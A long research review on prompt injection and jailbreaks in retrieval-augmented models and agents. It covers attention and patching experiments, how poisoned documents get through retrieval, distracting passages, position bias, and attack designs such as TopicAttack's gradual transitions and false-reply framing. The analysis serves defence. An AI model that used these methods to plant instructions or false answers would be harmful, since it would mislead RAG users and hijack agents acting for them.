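The study used only 51 AgentDojo samples, and for about a quarter of the heads the direction of the change was unstable when the data were resampled. It did not test RAG. Its labels also record whether an injection was present, not whether the model obeyed it, so the model may have stayed on its task in some of the attacked prompts.

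### Experiments that change attention

A stronger test is to change the attention and see whether the reply changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues did this for machine-generated strings that an attacker appends to a harmful request. They took 1,000 successful jailbreaks, mainly on Gemma 2 2B, and blocked the last few tokens of the prompt from attending to the string. The jailbreaks consistently failed. Blocking other parts of the sequence from attending to the string made them fail only occasionally.

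They also did the reverse, copying the attention output at those last tokens from a successful jailbreak into a failed one with the same request. In most of the 300 pairs tested, the failed attack then succeeded. Successful strings contributed over 1.5 times as much to the last token as other kinds of appended text, while the contribution of the harmful request almost disappeared. This agrees with the loss of attention that Hu and colleagues measured.

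For these strings, attention at the end of the prompt is a cause of the jailbreak. But the strings are unintelligible and appeared in the user's message next to a harmful question. Jailbreak text written in ordinary language and placed in a retrieved passage may work differently.

Blocking attention had a weaker effect on commands hidden in AgentDojo's tool outputs. *IterInject* (2026) prevented Qwen3.5-27B from attending to the injected text in its middle-to-late layers, which reversed 32% of 28 successful attacks. Blocking attention in the early layers reversed 14%, and blocking it in the last layers reversed 11%.

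*Eyes-on-Me* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from RAG systems that raising attention to a passage can raise its influence on the output. The researchers planted one document in a collection of 1,000 and used generators with at most about 2 billion parameters. In some attention heads, attention to the planted instruction correlated with the log-probability of the attacker's chosen output, with coefficients above 0.9. Documents designed to attract attention succeeded in 57.8% of tests, averaged over 18 combinations of question set, retriever and generator, compared with an average of 21.9% for earlier attacks.

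That comparison does not isolate the effect of the generator's attention, because both figures are overall success rates. The researchers also designed the documents to influence the retriever, so some of the gain may have come from the documents reaching the prompt more often. The wording of the documents differed in other ways too.

The link between attention and compliance is not always consistent. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that broad measures of where attention went did not explain which jailbreaks a model complied with. Halving or doubling the output of selected heads had weak and inconsistent effects, but completely removing the output of carefully chosen heads reduced compliance and left most harmless behaviour intact.

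### From recognising a command to acting on it

Attention can bring a command to the last token, but the model obeys only if it also treats the command as something to carry out. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) separated these steps in *Readable Before Actionable*. They first asked whether a model's internal vectors reveal a text's role, meaning whether the user wants the model to carry it out or only process it as data. For example, the same sentence asking for a sum can be a request in one prompt and part of a note to summarise in another.

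The researchers wrote 1,440 prompts in which a command's role, as an instruction or as data, varied independently of its wording and of quotation marks. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' vectors to identify the role. In the strictest test, quotation marks accompanied one role during training and the other during testing. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier given only surface features such as length and punctuation scored 0.508. Both models' vectors therefore contain information about whether a command is an instruction or data.

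Yu and colleagues then tested whether this information affects what the model does. They used patching, in which researchers replace a vector in one run of the model with one from another run and let the model continue. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on 100 pairs of prompts, one calling for a weather tool and the other for a calculator. In each pair, they took the part of the last token's vector that lies along the direction separating instructions from data, and transferred only that part from one prompt to the other. In layers 8 to 16, this never changed the choice of tool. In layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases, while transferring the rest of the vector changed it in only 4% to 7%.

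The role of a text was thus readable in earlier layers than those where editing that role changed the model's action. Yu and colleagues caution that the result shows sensitivity to an edit but does not establish that an unedited model decides in the same way.

Their tests on real attacks support that caution. In a separate set of 240 AgentDojo runs with injected commands in a simulated Slack workspace, 34.6% of attacks succeeded. Editing the vectors along the direction for instructions versus data hardly changed this rate, so researchers may be able to read a signal without being able to control the outcome through it. Editing them along a different direction, which the researchers had estimated by comparing earlier runs in which the model obeyed with ones in which it resisted, lowered the rate to 21.2%.

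The effect also depended on where they made the edit. In another 96 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, 84.4% of attacks succeeded without an edit. The rate fell to 31.3% when they edited the last token before the model's action and to 28.1% when they edited the injected text itself. Editing a random token barely changed the rate (83.3%). Adaptive attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 26.3% of the time before a fixed edit and 27.4% after it, so the edit gave no protection.

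### Where compliance can be reversed

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They gave models the role of a company's customer service agent, then sent messages telling them to abandon that role. When a model complied, they replaced the vector of the last prompt token at one layer with the average vector from runs in which the model had resisted, and counted how often it stopped complying.

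In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, a classifier could recognise an attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. Replacing the vector had little effect up to layer 18, but at layer 24 it reversed compliance in 90.5% of cases. Replacing only the attention output of layer 24 reversed it in 21.4%. Most of what determined the reply had therefore built up in earlier layers, and the attention weights of layer 24 alone would not explain the reply.

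The result was less clear for commands in retrieved text. Wen and colleagues wrote 600 prompts with a command hidden in a simulated knowledge-base entry, and Qwen3-4B complied with 150 of them. Replacing the model's vector with the average from the resistant cases reversed at most 43.3% of those 150 cases, at the last layer. But a random change of the same size at that layer reversed just as many, so the result does not show that the researchers had found a mechanism for resisting retrieved commands.

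They attribute this to the variety of the prompts. The 600 prompts covered 300 topics, so the average vector may have reflected differences in topic more than the difference between complying and resisting. In a smaller pilot with different prompts and 44 complying cases, they instead used vectors from attacks typed by the user, which reversed 95.5% of those cases at layer 24. For comparison, the average vector from the pilot's own resistant cases reversed 15.9% at that layer. The pilot suggests that retrieved and typed commands share a late stage of processing, but the most important control for such a claim is a random vector.

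A reversal in these experiments also means only that the model refused or kept to its assigned role, not that it answered a user's question.

Wen and colleagues found that further training changed how a model responded to attacks more than whether its vectors could be used to detect them. They compared Qwen3-4B with its base version, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions in a conversation. In both models, a classifier using vectors from the first layer separated attacks from ordinary questions perfectly. But the base version complied with 65% of attacks, compared with 28% for Qwen3-4B.

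Intervening in the late layers worked less well in other kinds of model. When Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering, replacing the vector reversed at most 21% of cases. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, it reversed at most 6%, compared with 4% for a random change. In agent tasks, replacing the vector did no better than a random change at any layer. Wen and colleagues suggest that in reasoning models and agents the decision is spread over many generated tokens. Results from one token in small models may therefore be poor evidence about large systems that reason at length before they reply.

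### "The model's attention was elsewhere"

In everyday language, this phrase may mean only that the model answered the user's question and did not follow the planted request. As a technical explanation, it means that the injected text had no effect because the relevant attention heads gave it little weight. The GPT-4 replies that Suo and colleagues collected cannot support that explanation, because outsiders have no access to the model's attention weights.

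In the canal example, at least three internal processes could lead to the answer "1869":

- The heads that affect the reply give the planted request little weight.
- Those heads give it considerable weight, but the values they pass on contribute little to the output.
- The model registers the request as part of a document, and its later layers do not treat it as a command.

Only the first matches the phrase. The results on text roles and on late layers make the third plausible, though nobody has shown that it explains why models ignore jailbreak text among clean passages.

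Researchers could test the first explanation on an open model by raising the attention scores of the planted passage without changing the prompt. If the model answered "1869" because the passage received too little weight, it should then obey or refuse more often. If nothing changed, the explanation would look less likely but could still be right, because partial changes to attention heads have had inconsistent effects on jailbreaks. Without such a test, it is more accurate to say that the model answered the question and did not act on the planted request.

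## How the relevance of a passage affects its influence

Suo and colleagues suggested that a model may ignore a jailbreak request because the other passages are relevant to the user's question. But a passage can be relevant in more than one way, and an attacker can make injected text relevant too.

### Three kinds of relevance

The search step measures how similar a passage is to the question, by comparing vectors or counting shared words. The user needs useful passages, which help the model give the right answer. An injected instruction fits the user's task well if a reply that follows it would still look like an answer to the user's question.

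The table rates four invented passages for the question of when the Suez Canal opened. The ratings are rough estimates.

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Usefulness for the answer | Fit of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quiz page that asks when the Suez Canal opened but leaves out the answer | High | None | No instruction |
| A diary entry about guests sailing through the new waterway at its inauguration in November 1869 | Lower | High | No instruction |
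| An undated page about the canal, with a request to write years in Roman numerals | High | None | Good |
| An undated page about the canal, with a request for a pancake recipe | High | None | Poor |

The quiz page would probably outrank the diary, although only the diary gives the year. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) reports a similar gap between relevance and usefulness in real collections. A document's topical relevance had a small positive correlation with how much it improved the model's output, and this correlation weakened as the number of retrieved documents (k) grew. More effective retrievers still generally led to better results.

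How well injected text fits depends on the user's request as well as the text itself. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies indirect prompt injections along nine dimensions, including their relationship to the user's authorised task, and notes that some of its labels require knowledge of that task. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) gives the example of a request in an e-mail, which the assistant should act on if the user has told it to act on the mail, but not if the user only wants the mail read. The paper also tested whether two injection detectors could separate e-mails that claimed the user's authorisation from neutral ones, using only the e-mail itself. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

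### The selection effect

A passage's similarity to the question largely determines whether the model sees it. Chang and colleagues tested this in January 2026 on 11 collections from BEIR, a standard set of retrieval benchmarks, ranging from 26,000 scientific documents to 8.8 million web passages. For each of 100 questions per collection, they planted one malicious document and checked whether it ranked in the top five. Documents that contained only the malicious instruction never ranked in the top five, regardless of the collection's size.

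The experiment used a single instruction unrelated to the topics of the collections. A jailbreak request about chemistry might be retrieved more often from a chemistry collection, so the result does not mean that the search step will always keep out text that nobody has adapted to it.

Chang and colleagues greatly improved the document's ranking by adding a short string of tokens, which an automated search had selected to increase the document's similarity to the question. With strings of five to ten tokens, the document ranked in the top five for nearly every question in seven of the collections. In a separate test, such a string raised the cosine similarity between various instructions and the question from around −0.1 to as high as 0.76.

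As a result, the injected text that reaches a model differs from most of what outsiders plant. Suppose outsiders plant 1,000 texts, of which 900 are bare instructions and 100 are adapted to include material that resembles the question. If the search step returns 1% of the bare instructions and 80% of the adapted texts, the model sees 9 bare instructions and 80 adapted texts. Adapted texts are 10% of what was planted but about 90% of the injected text in the prompt. An experiment that puts bare instructions straight into the prompt therefore tests a kind of text that the search step would seldom return.

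If a planted text resembles the question, adding a command to it does little to keep it out of the search results. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five documents for each question in two of the BEIR collections. With one embedding model, documents that contained only the question reached the search results for every question in both collections. Adding an instruction lowered this to 98.8% of questions in one collection and barely changed the quality of the ranking in the other. The study did not test whether a model would obey the instruction.

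*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that splitting documents into chunks often breaks up or dilutes the signals that make planted documents rank highly. It also reports that existing poisoning methods did much worse in pipelines with realistic chunking and reranking.

The generator, the model that writes the answer, may not treat a passage as relevant even if the embedding model rates it as similar to the query. The strings that Chang and colleagues used did not have to form readable sentences, so the generator may have received an odd string followed by an abrupt command. If an attacker instead writes fluent sentences about the canal, the generator also receives an on-topic passage. Both texts could reach the top five, but the generator might treat them differently.

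The collection's clean documents also affect the selection, because planted text has to outrank them. Chang and colleagues measured how similar the fifth-ranked clean document was to the question. On MS-MARCO, similarity was 0.82 for questions where the planted document failed to reach the top five and averaged 0.75 where it succeeded. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, similarity averaged about 0.64, and the planted document always reached the top five. Injected text is thus more likely to reach the prompt when the clean passages are less similar to the question.

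### The distracting effect

Even a passage that nobody has tampered with can lead a model astray. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure this. They give the model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to abstain if the passage does not contain the answer. The distracting effect is the probability that it fails to abstain:

DE = 1 − P(the model abstains | question, passage)

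Suppose a model abstains with probability 0.25 when it receives the canal question with a passage about a later widening of the canal. The distracting effect of that passage is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the passage were a bread recipe instead, the model might abstain with probability 0.98, which gives a distracting effect of 0.02.

A passage can have a high value without having misled the model, because the model may have ignored the instruction to abstain and answered "1869" from memory. Amiraz and colleagues therefore use the measure mainly to compare passages for the same question, since the model's memory should affect all their values about equally.

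The experiments covered four question sets and seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Irrelevant passages that ranked higher in the search results were more distracting on average, and adding a reranker made those in the top positions even more distracting. Passages that the search step wrongly treats as answers also tend to mislead the generator.

Being on the right topic was not enough to make a passage highly distracting. The researchers had a language model write four kinds of misleading passage. One kind discussed a closely related topic without giving an answer, and it distracted the models least. The other three contained a wrong answer, presented as hypothetical, denied outright or marked as uncertain. The uncertain statements were the most distracting on average. Passages with a wrong answer are probably more distracting because they contain something the model can copy, such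 as a year next to the words "Suez Canal", whereas a bread recipe contains no plausible candidate.

In one example, the question was which film features the song "On the Road Again", and the correct answer was *Honeysuckle Rose*. A generated passage named *Smokey and the Bandit II* but described its connection to the song as a popular misconception. The passage's distracting effect was 0.97 for Llama 3.2 3B, 0.31 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.04 for Llama 3.3 70B. Falcon-3-3B, another small model, named the wrong film even though the prompt also contained a passage with the right one.

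Amiraz and colleagues tested how much harm such passages do when the answer is available by pairing a passage containing the answer with either a weak distractor (distracting effect below 0.2) or a hard one (above 0.8). The table covers four of the seven models on Natural Questions. It gives the percentage of correct answers with the answer passage alone and the percentage points lost after adding a distractor, averaged over both orders of the passages.

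| Model | Correct with answer passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6 | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1 | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 80.9 | 5.4 | 11.5 |

Across all seven models, a hard distractor lowered scores by 5.9 to 11.5 points and a weak one by at most 5.4. Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024), whose work Amiraz and colleagues build on, had similarly found that related passages without the answer lowered answer quality, while random passages did not.

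The models still answered most questions correctly with a hard distractor in the prompt. They did much worse when none of the five passages contained the answer. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 56.7% with an answer passage and 12.8% without one. Much of that gap reflects missing information, but some of it comes from distraction. Further training raised the model's accuracy without an answer passage to 21.0% when it used ordinary retrieved passages, and to 32.0% when it used hard distractors. The test questions were not in the training data, so the original model had probably already stored some of the answers but followed the passages instead.

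These results concern wrong answers and may not apply to injected commands. A jailbreak request doesn't suggest a year for the canal's opening, so it should distract a model less than a false date would. The measure could not distinguish distraction from obedience to a command, because a model that obeyed an injected command instead of abstaining would also produce a value close to 1.

### Which of two conflicting passages wins

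Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, studied the case where two passages both bear on the question but disagree. They collected disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and found real web pages arguing for each answer. They then gave a model one paragraph from each side and told it to answer using only that text. The win rate of a paragraph is the share of such contests in which the model's answer agrees with it:

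win rate = contests in which the answer agrees with the paragraph / all its contests

If a paragraph is paired with five opposing paragraphs, once in each order, there are ten comparisons. If the model's answer agrees with the paragraph in seven of them, the paragraph's win rate is 70%.

With four of the five models, all but GPT-4, paragraphs won more often when their vectors were more similar to the question's. Wan and colleagues also edited the paragraphs to find out what caused a win. A paragraph's win rate rose substantially when they added an opening sentence that named the question as its topic, although the evidence stayed the same. Changes that might impress a human reader, such as adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone, had little effect or lowered the win rate.

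The edits are stronger evidence than the correlation, because a paragraph that resembles the question may also contain better arguments. But the models date from 2023, and every contest had two paragraphs, both of which the researchers had screened for relevance. The exception for GPT-4 is another reason not to assume that current models behave the same way.

Later studies have tested related questions instead of repeating this one. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence on most measures, but models did not properly reduce their confidence when evidence was unreliable. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Schuster and colleagues on 13 open-weight models, in which repeating a claim could reverse a model's preference for the more credible source. Both findings are consistent with Wan and colleagues'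 view that models are poor judges of how far to trust a passage, but neither isolates the effect of relevance.

The clearest risk from injected text is a false statement. A planted page that states the user's question and then gives the wrong year, 1879, has the kind of relevance that made passages more influential in these comparisons. A planted command isn't evidence for an answer, so its success may depend more on how well it fits the task.

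### Injected instructions that fit the task

*TopicAttack* (2025) is based on the idea that models ignore many injected instructions because the instructions appear abruptly in text about something else. The attack inserts an invented conversation that leads gradually from the document's topic to the instruction. The researchers tested ten models, from Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4.1. In the main experiment, they added the attack to documents that accompanied 900 questions. The injected tasks involved advertising, phishing and propaganda, and an attack counted as successful if the reply contained what the instruction asked for.

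The table shows success rates in percent for four of the models. "Best abrupt" is the highest rate among five attacks without a gradual transition, including the bare instruction. For the last three columns, the developer's software repeated the user's question after the document as a simple defence.

| Model | Bare instruction | Best abrupt | Gradual | Bare, question repeated | Best abrupt, question repeated | Gradual, question repeated |
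|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4 | 85.8 | 96.4 | 27.7 | 42.2 | 79.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.7 | 80.8 | 96.8 | 8.1 | 33.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 96.0 | 100.0 | 8.9 | 9.8 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.6 | 98.3 | 100.0 | 9.9 | 16.2 | 61.9 |

Without the defence, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 ignored most bare instructions but followed nearly all of the best abrupt ones, so an attacker can succeed without changing the topic gradually. The gradual version had a much larger advantage when the user's question came after the document.

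In tests on AI agents, the gradual attack had the highest success rate in 8 of 12 combinations of a large open model and a defence. Against versions of two small models that developers had trained to resist injections, it succeeded in 90.7% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, where no abrupt attack exceeded 4.3%, but in only 0.4% on Llama 3 8B.

The researchers also measured attention in the form of a ratio:

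attention ratio = average attention to the injected instruction / average attention to the user's instruction

The gradual attack had the highest ratio in all three settings tested, one without a defence and two with models trained to resist injections. Higher ratios correlated with higher success rates, but, like the correlations in Attention Tracker, this does not show that the shift in attention caused the model to obey. The gradual attack also lowered the instruction's perplexity, meaning that the model could predict it more easily.

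The attack adds more than a change of topic. The invented conversation opens with a reply suggesting that the user's task is already finished, and a reminder after the instruction tells the model to follow nothing else. These effects are easiest to separate for Llama 3.1 8B on the study's second question set, with the user's question repeated. An abrupt attack with a false reply succeeded in 26.0% of cases, while the gradual attack succeeded in 46.8% without its reminder and 72.7% with it. The rise from 26.0% to 46.8% best estimates the transition's effect, but it also includes the effect of several extra turns of conversation. Separating the two would require a control conversation of the same length that stayed on the original topic until the instruction appeared.

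Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, varied the attacker's goal. In their example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes. An attacker could add an instruction to abandon the announcement and print a single word, or to move the starting time from 10 to 11 a.m., which would still produce an announcement that looks like what the user wanted.

Gong and colleagues tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks. They allowed three attacks per task and counted a task as a failure if at least one attack worked, excluding errors that the model also made without an attack. For every model, attacks aimed at an incorrect but plausible reply had a higher failure rate than attacks with fixed, unrelated targets, by 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points. For attacks aimed at harmful changes to an otherwise suitable reply, the increase was 1.7 to 17.3 points. Meta-SecAlign-70B,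 a model trained to resist injections, failed on 3.2% of tasks with unrelated targets, 36.7% with incorrect ones and 18.4% with harmful ones. However, a language model with access to a correct answer had tailored the instructions to each task, and a real attacker might lack that help.

Results from AI agents suggest the same effect but are weaker evidence. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), injections never succeeded in some scenarios, and those injections asked for actions far removed from the user's task. In one such scenario, the agent was writing a thank-you message and the injection told it to send a hidden copy to a stranger. The researchers note that they did not control for this distance, so other differences between the scenarios may explain the result.

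Labelling a malicious request as relevant may do little to increase its influence. In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed list of actions instead of generating text. They used 510 cases in which a tool's output contained a malicious request, and introduced the request as "additional", "related" or "directly related" material. Compared with "additional", "related" lowered the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.0025, and "directly related" raised it by 0.0030. Both changes were smaller than 0.02, which they had set before the experiment as the smallest effect that would matter in practice.

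This seems to conflict with the large effect that Wan and colleagues obtained from one introductory sentence. But their sentence repeated the question, while Wu and Lim only asserted a connection in their labels. Wan and colleagues also measured which evidence a model accepts, whereas Wu and Lim measured which action it selects. Jev seldom chose the attacker's action under any wording, so it may not be a good guide to models that write text.

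### Protection from clean passages and its limits

Relevant clean passages protect the answer by competing with injected text for places in the top-k context and, when they contain the answer, by letting the model complete the user's task. Wu and Lim found a similar pattern in an exploratory analysis of attacks that they had improved over many attempts. One of 468 attacks succeeded when Jev initially favoured the safe action by a wide margin and the malicious request was only part of a longer tool output. About 17 of the other 42 attacks succeeded, where the margin was narrow or the attacker controlled most of the output. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a clear correct choice makes a model harder to redirect.

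Injected text weakens this protection when it is relevant to the question, and because the retriever selects for similarity, any text that reaches the prompt is at least somewhat similar to the question. A relevance filter may therefore fail to remove it. However, the attacker's goal limits how well the text can also fit the task. In an answer about the Suez Canal, a false date can replace 1869 and the answer will still look normal, but weapon-making instructions would be out of place even if the passage leads up to them gradually. On this reasoning, models should resist jailbreak requests better than false statements when both appear among useful clean passages.

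Li and colleagues' rerun of MutedRAG is consistent with that, since plausible statements made GPT-5.2 refuse far more questions than framed jailbreak requests did. But a model can still follow planted text that fits the question poorly. Chang and colleagues tested a planted instruction to answer "Yes", and it worked even on a question about a series of books.

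## How position in the prompt affects what is followed

The software that assembles a prompt must order the passages. In the canal example, the planted page could be first, third or last among the five, with its wording and the clean passages unchanged. If the model followed the page's instructions in one position and ignored them in another, the cause would be position bias.

An attacker rarely chooses directly where a planted page appears in the prompt, because its position depends on the search step's ranking and on the prompt template. Some systems list the highest-ranked passage first and others list it last, so a planted page that closely resembles the question may appear at either end of the list.

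### How position bias arises

Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the earlier a token appears, the more tokens can draw on it. Over several layers, this gives early tokens an advantage at the end of the prompt. The last token attends to them directly and also to the tokens in between, whose vectors already contain information from the start of the prompt. A single layer gives no such advantage, since the last token can attend to every token.

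Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculated how this effect grows in a network with random parameters, before any training. Attention in such a network is spread about evenly, so the third token gives a third of its weight to itself and a third to each of the two tokens before it. In matrix form, token i gives token j the weight

Mᵢⱼ = 1/i for j ≤ i, and 0 otherwise

After H layers, the influence of token j on the last token L is the entry in row L and column j of the matrix M^H.

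Take five tokens and two layers. In the second layer, the last token gives a fifth of its weight to each of the five. But half of the second token's vector now comes from the first token, as does a third of the third token's, and so on. The first token's total share is

1/5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 46%

The last token's share is only 1/5 × 1/5 = 4%.

Real models also have residual connections, which means that each layer adds the attention output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it. The last token thus keeps some of its own content. Chowdhury represents this by replacing M with

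N = (1 − α)I + αM

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and α is the weight of the attention output. The last column of the table uses α = 1/2.

| Token | One layer, attention only | Two layers, attention only | Two layers with residual connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 46% | 21% |
| 2 | 20% | 26% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 4 | 20% | 9% | 12% |
| 5 (last) | 20% | 4% | 36% |

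With residual connections, the shares are high at both ends, but only the last token gains at the end, and the fourth token has the smallest share. The last token of a RAG prompt usually belongs to the template or the question, so in this simple model residual connections don't raise the last passage's share.

Position encodings, which make an attention score depend on the distance between two tokens as well as on their content, can extend the advantage to nearby tokens. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from the score for every token of distance. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with their position. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved for a simplified network that both methods make attention within one layer fall with distance, though it falls much more gradually with RoPE.

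The causal mask works against this as layers accumulate. With a fixed penalty m and t layers, Wu and colleagues find that a token's greatest total influence comes from about

x* = t / (eᵐ − 1)

tokens earlier. With 24 layers and m = 0.1, that is 228 tokens back. Raising m to 0.5 brings it to 37, and doubling the number of layers doubles the distance. The formula assumes a network with attention only, so it shows the direction of each effect but not where the peak would lie in a real model.

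Without residual connections, the same theory predicts that nearly all influence in a very deep network comes from the first token, which is not what researchers observe. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) adds residual connections whose strength varies from layer to layer, and estimates that strength from the models themselves. It compares each position's predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of model and data set. The average discrepancy was 0.09, against 0.62 without residual connections. The predicted profiles were broad and often U-shaped.

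The first few tokens of a prompt, which researchers call attention sinks, often receive a great deal of attention regardless of their meaning. Wu and colleagues link these sinks to softmax, which never gives a visible token a weight of exactly zero, so every later token keeps drawing on the first one, directly or through other tokens. They cite experiments in which a function that can produce zero weights reduced the sinks. In a RAG prompt, the first token normally belongs to the template or the operator's instructions, so a sink there doesn't directly help a planted page, even if it is the first passage.

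Training data also affect which positions a model favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find an item's label in a list of eight labelled items. When the right item was equally likely to be anywhere in the training lists, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. When it was always first or last, two-layer networks with position encodings did best at both ends and worst in the middle. This U-shape did not appear with unbiased training data or with the other biases the researchers tested.

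Chowdhury nevertheless found a U-shape in untrained networks, including a 24-layer Qwen2 model, and it was almost identical with and without RoPE. Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each position would alter the model's final vector, whereas Wu and colleagues measured how often a trained network found the right label. Chowdhury does not treat this sensitivity as a measure of accuracy, or claim that training cannot overcome the bias. The trained Qwen2 model kept the broad U-shape but had sharp peaks at the boundaries between documents. The architecture seems to create an initial bias that training can reshape, which would explain why models with similar designs respond differently to position.

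### The U-shaped curve and its exceptions

Liu and colleagues (2023) put a passage containing the answer to a question at different positions among distractor passages. Models answered most accurately when that passage was near the beginning or end of the context. The 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and Claude did much worse when it was in the middle, a pattern that the paper made widely known as "lost in the middle".

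Later tests found other patterns of position bias. In 2025, *Lost but Not Only in the Middle* (Hutter, Rau and colleagues) tested four open models on Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA, placing one answer passage in every possible position among five or ten documents and varying the documents around it. The three larger models showed no significant position bias when the other documents were chosen at random. All of them showed it when the other documents were hard distractors, which were on topic but lacked the answer.

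Whether moving the answer later in the prompt helped or hurt depended on the model. On NQ with five documents and hard distractors, moving the answer from first to last place lowered the score of Llama 2 7B by 12.45% and that of Solar 10.7B by 2.72%, but raised Mixtral's by 6.81%. With random documents, the same move changed none of the three scores by more than about 2%. On HotpotQA, Llama 2 did better with the answer in second, third or fourth place than in first or fifth, the reverse of the usual pattern. Position made less difference with ten documents than with five.

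These results suggest that position matters most when the model must choose between similar passages. A bread recipe is easy to ignore anywhere in the prompt. A planted page that reads like an account of the canal is harder to distinguish from the other passages, so its position may matter more, but Hutter and colleagues did not test planted text.

Models also differ when there is no single right answer. In *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave models the web pages of eight competing products in random order and recorded which product each reply mentioned first. The influence of the product's name, its page and the page's position in the prompt varied considerably between models.

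The effect can also be very small. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Iratni, Boughanem and Dkaki, 2025) used questions whose answers require facts from two to four passages. With five passages in the prompt, the share of exactly correct answers was 54.5% when the relevant ones came first, 53.9% when they were in the middle and 55.7% when they came last. Accuracy was lowest in the middle, which is consistent with the U-shaped curve, but the largest gap was under two percentage points.

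### Controlled prompts and real retrieval

If models favour certain positions in the prompt, putting the best passages there should improve the answers. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues tested this in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (May 2025), first with prompts they had composed and then with real search results.

The experiments used three question sets (PopQA, NQ and TriviaQA) and a collection of 27.5 million Wikipedia passages. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether the answers were correct. Each question set provided 500 questions for the controlled prompts and another 500 for the tests with real retrieval.

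Each controlled prompt contained one hard distractor among weak ones, and the position of the hard distractor varied between prompts. Irrelevant passages were classed as hard or weak by their distracting effect, using the same thresholds as Amiraz and colleagues. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the distracting effect of the whole set was 36–44% when the hard distractor was at the beginning or end, and 28–34% when it was in the middle.

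The effect of the passage containing the answer followed a similar curve across positions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen 2.5 7B with five passages, by the position of the answer and the hard distractor.

| Hard distractor | Answer 1st | Answer 2nd | Answer 3rd | Answer 4th | Answer 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In third place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
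| In fifth place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

Without a hard distractor, scores for the best and worst answer positions differ by less than four points. Adding a hard distractor lowers the score by five to eight points, so its presence matters more than where either passage is placed. But when the answer was first or second, moving the distractor from third to fifth lowered the score by another 2.3 points.

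The Llama models were less sensitive to where the answer appeared. Cuconasu and colleagues suggest that Llama's developers may have trained the models against this problem, which was well known by then. Another explanation they offer is that a model that has memorized the answer loses little by overlooking it in the prompt. The largest Llama model answered 92.2% of the TriviaQA questions correctly without any passages. On PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, the three smaller of the four models depended more on position. For all four models, however, a hard distractor generally had the strongest effect at either end.

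Memory would also complicate a test with the canal question. Most models have probably memorised the answer, 1869, so a correct response would not show that a clean passage in a favoured position had kept the model on task.

The second part of the study used the passages that the search step returned. With the dense retriever, which compares vectors, 62.8% of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages, and adding a reranker raised this to 65.5%. With BM25, an older word-matching method, the share was 50.5%. The better search methods found more relevant passages but also more misleading ones, and tended to rank both near the top.

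Cuconasu and colleagues then arranged the passages in five ways. Two were based on each model's results with the controlled prompts. One put the highest-ranked passages where the model made best use of an answer, and the other put them where distractors did least harm. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the top five passages from the dense retriever and reranker.

| Arrangement | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
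|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 68.5 | 65.8 | 69.1 | 74.3 |
| Highest-ranked last | 71.3 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 74.4 |
| Random | 71.0 | 66.7 | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Best places for an answer | 71.7 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 74.3 |
| Least harmful places for a distractor | 70.8 | 66.2 | 69.3 | 75.5 |

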